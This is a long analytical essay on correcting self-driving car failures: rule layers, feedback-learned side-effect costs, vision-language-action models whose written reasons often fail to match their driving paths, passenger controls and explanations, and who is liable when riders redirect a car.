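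Much everyday knowledge consists of rules that normally hold. Birds fly, for example, but penguins don't. Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues (2021), in *AUTO-DISCERN*, built a driving program out of such default rules, each with exceptions that can block it. The program is old by the standards of this field, but it shows clearly how the method works. One of its rules covers moving to the left lane:

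- **Default:** consider moving left if something other than a motor vehicle is in the lane within 20 metres, and the car can't drive over it but can steer round it.
- **Exception:** don't move left unless the left lane is clear.

If the object is a fallen branch and the left lane is empty, the default applies and the car changes lanes. If a cyclist is in the left lane, the exception blocks the lane change, and a separate rule makes the car brake once the branch is within stopping distance. If the object is a plastic bag, the default does not apply because the car can drive over it, but other software must first identify the object as a bag.

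The program had 35 rules and could print the chain of rules behind each decision, so engineers could easily trace a mistake. Kothawade and colleagues ran it on hand-labelled frames from real driving recordings. It averaged 0.1 to 0.4 seconds per frame, depending on the surroundings, and took 0.87 seconds at most.

The paper argues that a rule-based system will always decide correctly if its rules and inputs are correct. This is nearly true by definition, and it is little reassurance because breaches tend to come from a missing rule or a wrong input. In the paper's lane-change example, the program concludes that the left lane is clear because it has no evidence of anything in it. The Cruise collision showed how badly that inference can fail when the sensors can't see someone.

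Five years later, another team at the same university, Kimbrell and colleagues, left the driving to other software and used rules only to correct the perception system's output. Their rules are based on how other drivers behave. If several vehicles are crossing a junction from the side, the light facing the car is probably red. If several vehicles change lanes at the same spot and there is no junction nearby to explain it, something is probably in the road, even if the cameras have not detected it.

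The rules were tested in the CARLA driving simulator, with 100 to 200 vehicles in the traffic-light recordings and some bad weather. The rules were always active in some tests, while in others the program used them only when the perception system's uncertainty was unusually high. The table gives the range of accuracy across recordings.

| What the car had to detect | When the rules were active | Perception alone | With rules |
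|---|---|---|---|
| Red lights | Always | 24–76% | 41–85% |
| Red lights, with noise added | When uncertain | 61–79% | 83–96% |
| A stopped vehicle blocking the road | Always | 23–93% | 100% |
| Animals in the road | When uncertain | 93–94% | 95–96% |

The rules helped in every recording, but the perfect score for stopped vehicles means little because every frame in that test contained an obstruction. A program that always reported one would also have scored 100%. Few frames in the animal test contained an animal, so the perception system could miss every animal and still be at least 93% accurate. With the rules, the system detected 29% of the animals in one town and 33% in the other, with no false alarms.

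The red-light results are more informative, although the perception system was so poor that almost any second opinion would have helped. Kimbrell and colleagues used the rules' answer whenever it differed from the perception system's, and they put the rules' accuracy at between 70% and about 95%. If a much better perception system read 99% of lights correctly, the rules were right 90% of the time, and their errors were unrelated, then over 10,000 readings the rules would correct 90 mistakes and introduce 990 new ones. Consulting the rules only when perception is uncertain avoids most of these new mistakes. So does looking again when the two disagree, which Kimbrell and colleagues suggest as an alternative.

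The standard objection to written rules is that they never cover every case. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes an example from Boston, where driverless cars stopped for seagulls that stood in the street and refused to move. Developers sensibly added the knowledge that a car can edge forward to startle the birds, but only after the problem had occurred on the road.

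Existing traffic rules don't supply common sense, because people wrote them for readers who already have it. Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, translated the junction rules of Britain's Highway Code into a form that a program can use. One rule is to stop at the line and wait for a "safe gap" in the traffic, and others call for extra care. A program can follow these rules only if somebody defines a safe gap and specifies what extra care involves.

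Kimbrell and colleagues reply that a rule layer doesn't have to be complete. *AUTO-DISCERN* needed a rule for every driving decision, whereas their layer acts only where a rule applies and otherwise leaves the car's software alone. This answers the objection well, provided nobody expects the layer to help with something new. Their claim that the approach will always bring an improvement is too strong, because a wrong rule can override a correct detection.

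Written rules therefore suit breaches that a company has already seen and can describe. For example, a rule could treat an empty lane as open unless a row of cones blocks its entrance, and still allow the car through if a road worker waves traffic on. Watching other drivers could also have helped the Waymo that got stuck under a bridge in Atlanta while cars in the next lane passed fairly easily.

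### Learning a missing cost from feedback

Some breaches are hard to write rules for because they are matters of degree. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe an autonomous car that yields to pedestrians and obeys traffic law, but drives through puddles at full speed and splashes people on the pavement. Its planner minimises travel time effectively, but its designers did not specify that splashing people is bad.

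The obvious repair is to redesign the cost function, but that can make the car worse at its main task or create new risks, so engineers have to test everything again. For harm that is unpleasant but not dangerous, Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a lighter method from their earlier work:

1. The car keeps its existing model and its main objective, here a short travel time.
2. People give feedback on what the car does, with a larger penalty for a worse side effect.
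3. The system learns from this feedback to predict the penalty for an action in a given situation.
4. The planner looks for the plan with the lowest total penalty, without letting the main objective suffer by more than a fixed allowance, called the slack.

For the puddles, the last step amounts to

minimise total splash penalty, subject to travel time ≤ fastest time + slack

Suppose a car's route passes three puddles with people beside them, and the learned penalties for splashing each group are 5, 3 and 1. Slowing down for a puddle adds 6 seconds to the trip. With no slack, the car splashes everyone. With 15 seconds of slack, it can slow down twice, so it spares the two groups with the highest penalties and splashes the third. It needs 18 seconds of slack to spare all three.

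The advantage of a slack is that nobody has to decide how many seconds of delay are acceptable to avoid splashing one pedestrian. An ordinary cost function needs that number, and people find it hard to give. They can more easily say that a trip may take 15 seconds longer. But somebody still has to set that allowance, and if it is fixed, the car can use it up before reaching the last puddle.

In the rain case, feedback from soaked passengers would teach the system to penalize letting people out in the open when it rains. The two stops are 15 points apart in the dry-weather calculation, so a slack of at least 15 points would then allow the car to choose the stop under the canopy.

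The system can learn the right lesson only if it can detect what made the action bad. If its description of the scene includes puddles but not pedestrians, it will learn to slow down for every puddle, even on empty roads. Feedback is also expensive to collect, and it may be biased or arrive late, as Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge. In the puddle example, the pedestrians who get splashed aren't customers, and the passenger may not notice. A company that learned only from its riders would train its cars to look after riders, and the cars might not learn to avoid splashing pedestrians.

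*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) addresses the effort of collecting feedback by combining several kinds, both explicit and implicit. In four simulated settings, its method reduced side effects while using feedback efficiently. These results are encouraging, but simulated feedback is much easier to interpret than real complaints, which a support agent may file as refund requests. The monitors that flag suspicious trips could help by selecting which trips people should judge.

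This method is wrong for floodwater because it puts the main task first and reduces harm only within the slack. A car with too little slack would drive into the flood to arrive on time. Saisubramanian and colleagues say the method isn't suitable for safety-critical harm. It is suited to correcting poor drop-offs, splashes and needlessly awkward routes, which happen often enough to generate feedback and rarely hurt anyone.

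### Driving models that reason in words

Rules and learned costs both depend on somebody having already noticed the problem. Developers hope that a model with broad knowledge can handle scenes nobody has prepared it for. One such model is the vision-language-action model, a vision-language model that also produces a path for the car. Many of these models first write a short explanation, such as "The car should slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing."

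*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chipmaker Nvidia, describes a model that takes in images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, writes a reason linking something in the scene to a driving decision, and then produces a 64-point path covering about six seconds. Nvidia wanted specific reasons because many existing training sets contain vague ones, such as advice to be cautious, or causes that don't explain the decision, such as sunny weather.

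A model trained only to copy good examples can invent causes that aren't in the scene or choose a path that doesn't match what it wrote, so Nvidia added a final stage of training with a three-part reward. For the first part, another AI model grades the written reason from 0 to 5 against a reference answer. For the second, a simple program converts the path into actions such as braking or steering left, and gives 1 point if both speed and direction match the text and 0 otherwise. The third part favours paths that are smooth, free of collisions and close to what a human driver did.

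On difficult cases, the model planned up to 12% more accurately than a version that produced only a path. In simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. The final stage of training improved the consistency between its reasoning and its actions by 37%. These are relative improvements, so they don't establish that the remaining errors are rare enough for a driverless car.

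Delay is less of an obstacle than it was for early monitors. In road tests, the model took 99 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) examines the delay in a model from the same family and presents a redesign that uses a single pass of reasoning. This removes the main bottleneck, and the next step to speed up is the one that generates the path.

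It is less clear how much the written reason affects the driving. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including two of Nvidia's. They changed the text but kept the images the same, for example by replacing a reason to stop for a pedestrian with a statement that the way ahead was clear. They then measured how far the path moved, subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording, and compared the result with the effect of blanking out the cameras.

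For Alpamayo-1.5, the newer Nvidia model, changing the meaning of the text moved the path 14% to 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. For two models from other developers, AutoVLA and ORION, the figure averaged about 3%. Their paths depended more on having some text than on what it meant, since deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler moved them about 16% as much as blanking the cameras did.

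A weak response to false text can be correct. If the cameras show a pedestrian and somebody has altered the text to say that the road is clear, a good driving model should ignore the text. The weak response is mainly a problem for anyone who wants to use the text to explain the model's driving.

In another test, which needed no tampering, they took the scenes where a model had written that it would go left or right and checked which side its path ended on.

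| Model | Recordings | Scenes with a stated direction | Path ended on that side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | DriveLM | 202 | 187 (93%) |
| AutoVLA | PhysicalAI-AV | 74 | 66 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1 | PhysicalAI-AV | 121 | 59 (49%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | PhysicalAI-AV | 155 | 71 (46%) |

The Nvidia models' statements did about as well as a coin toss. The test is somewhat harsh on them because some of the statements concern small nudges within a lane. On a road that bends to the right, a car can nudge left round a parked van and still end up to the right of where it was pointing. Even so, reinforcement learning, which Nvidia uses for the final stage of training, doesn't seem to have solved the problem. The newer model, Alpamayo-1.5, had gone through it but did no better than the tested version of Alpamayo-R1, which had not.

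AutoVLA's high score is also less reassuring than it looks, because the model's path hardly changes when somebody rewrites its text. The text therefore probably doesn't steer the car, even though the path usually agrees with it. The text and the path may both follow from the navigation instruction that the model receives.

Finally, Manalu and colleagues edited objects out of the images. The models' new explanations stopped mentioning the missing objects, which is a good sign that the text depends on what the cameras show. But the path didn't always change to match the explanation. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's explanation changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, while its path stayed about the same.

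The *nuReasoning* results suggest that learning to reason in words may still help a model learn what matters in a scene, even if the words don't control each decision afterwards. An engineer therefore can't assume that a model's sensible explanation after a breach gives the cause.

These models are the most promising remedy for semantic anomalies that a written rule is unlikely to cover, such as a truck carrying unlit traffic lights. They are less obviously useful for choosing a drop-off point, because a six-second path is too short for comparing two hotel entrances. However, Alpamayo-R1 accepts text such as a user's command, so a passenger's request could in principle reach the part of the system that drives.

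### Giving the passenger a say

A passenger often knows what the car has got wrong, and the simplest correction may be to let them fix it. Waymo's "Pull ahead" button allows this in a limited way at drop-off. Deng and He found on their own rides that the Chinese operator Pony.ai lets riders move the pick-up point by dragging it on their phone screen.

The feature helped only partly. The researchers had to guess how distances on the screen corresponded to distances on the street, and they could move the spot only slightly forwards or backwards. That would be enough to cover the 12 metres to a hotel canopy if the car offered the feature at drop-off, but it would do little for somebody beside a 200-metre guardrail, particularly if the map didn't show the guardrail. A scale in metres, a camera image of the kerb and a warning about barriers would be simple improvements.

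Speech would let a passenger give the purpose of a trip as well as the destination. A rider who asks for the covered entrance, for example, gives the planner information that a pin on a map does not contain. One of the riders Deng and He interviewed wanted to ask for a smoother ride when travelling with an elderly or pregnant passenger. Some robotaxis already accept spoken commands, but these control the volume and the air conditioning.

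Tandon and colleagues argue that passengers with disabilities especially need this kind of exchange. A car may correctly choose a kerb with a ramp for a wheelchair user but fail to recognise that construction equipment is blocking the ramp. The passenger can see the problem and tell the car. The car also has to communicate in a form the passenger can use, since a blind passenger can't drag a dot across a map and may need sound or vibration to find the car.

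The system has to check a passenger's spoken request before acting on it, as it would an instruction from someone at an emergency scene. If it can't comply, it should give the reason, because the passenger may then suggest something better.

The explanations that cars currently give riders are poor. One rider in China said the car sometimes announced that the traffic was a bit complex, always in what seemed to be the same sentence. Riders mostly wanted explanations when something unusual happened, such as hard braking or a long stop. One wanted the car to report an accident ahead and ask whether to change the route.

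Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025), in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, studied what people would ask if the car could answer. They showed 17 people six half-minute videos, most of them of crashes or near-crashes, while a researcher secretly played the part of the car in a text chat. The participants asked more than 300 questions, which fell into five groups:

| What people wanted | Share of questions | Example, paraphrased |
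|---|---|---|
| To rebuild trust after something went wrong | 23.9% | Was anyone hurt? |
| To learn what the car can do and how it works | 23.3% | How often can it detect road signs? |
| To test a theory about what happened | 18.5% | Did the rain affect the brakes? |
| To challenge a decision | 18.5% | Why did it move off with a car in front? |
| To learn about the surroundings or the car's condition | 15.5% | Are the sensors working? |

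Some of the challenges were really instructions, such as asking the car to slow down or pull over. An explanation alone wouldn't have satisfied the people who made them.

In a second study, 83 people watched crash and near-crash videos and then took a quiz about them. Some also read a written account of the event, some could question a chatbot, some had both and some had neither. The median score was about 65% with the written account, whether or not people also had the chatbot, and 57% with neither. It was 58% with the chatbot alone, which wasn't a statistically significant improvement. Only 42% of the questions asked by people with just the chatbot were about the event they had watched.

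A robotaxi should therefore give a short account without being asked. The size of the benefit is uncertain, though, because Molaei and colleagues drew the quiz answers and the written accounts from the same expert notes, so the quiz partly tested people's memory of the accounts. The videos also came from human-driven cars that the researchers presented as autonomous. Experts had already worked out what happened in each video, whereas a real robotaxi would have to produce the account itself. Manalu and colleagues' results suggest that a fluent account could easily be wrong about why the car acted.

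Control and explanation work best for misjudged purposes, where the rider has information the car lacks and a few seconds to use it. They don't help an empty car in a flood. If a passenger has to correct the car at the same hotel every time it rains, the company should fix the planner instead of relying on the passenger.

### Who is responsible when a rider redirects the car?

On their Pony.ai rides, Deng and He noticed that moving the car even slightly raised the question of who would be responsible for the result. One of their interviewees already worried that a rider might be to blame for an accident just for having ordered the trip. Another preferred not to have a speed setting, because anyone who turned it up would be responsible if the car then failed to react in time.

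The user of a fully self-driving car probably isn't liable for how it drives. Sartor and colleagues explain that liability falls mostly on the car's manufacturers and programmers, who may be liable if the product is defective or drives less well than a careful person would in the same conditions. A user with no steering wheel or pedals can't intervene, so they aren't responsible for the driving. Britain's Highway Code similarly tells people that they aren't responsible for how a self-driving vehicle drives in a valid situation. Users become liable mainly if they ask the system to switch off, or if the car goes beyond the limits of its operational design domain.

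A rider who moves the stopping point is doing something much closer to instructing a taxi driver than to driving. A careful taxi driver refuses a passenger's request to stop across a fire station exit, and one who agrees can't put all the blame on the passenger. Likewise, an operator that lets riders propose a stop should remain responsible for accepting it, because the operator has the sensors, the map and the power to refuse, while the rider has only a dot on a small screen. Courts may still divide the blame differently if a rider deliberately gives false information, such as by claiming to own a blocked driveway, or opens a door into a cyclist after a warning.

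A speed setting is harder, because the rider would be knowingly trading safety for time. The operator could avoid most of the problem by offering only speeds it considers safe and would defend as its own choice. It should also tell riders before they use the control that the car will reject unsafe requests, and record what the rider asked for, what the car detected and why it agreed. Otherwise, cautious riders may leave the control alone and walk along the guardrail.
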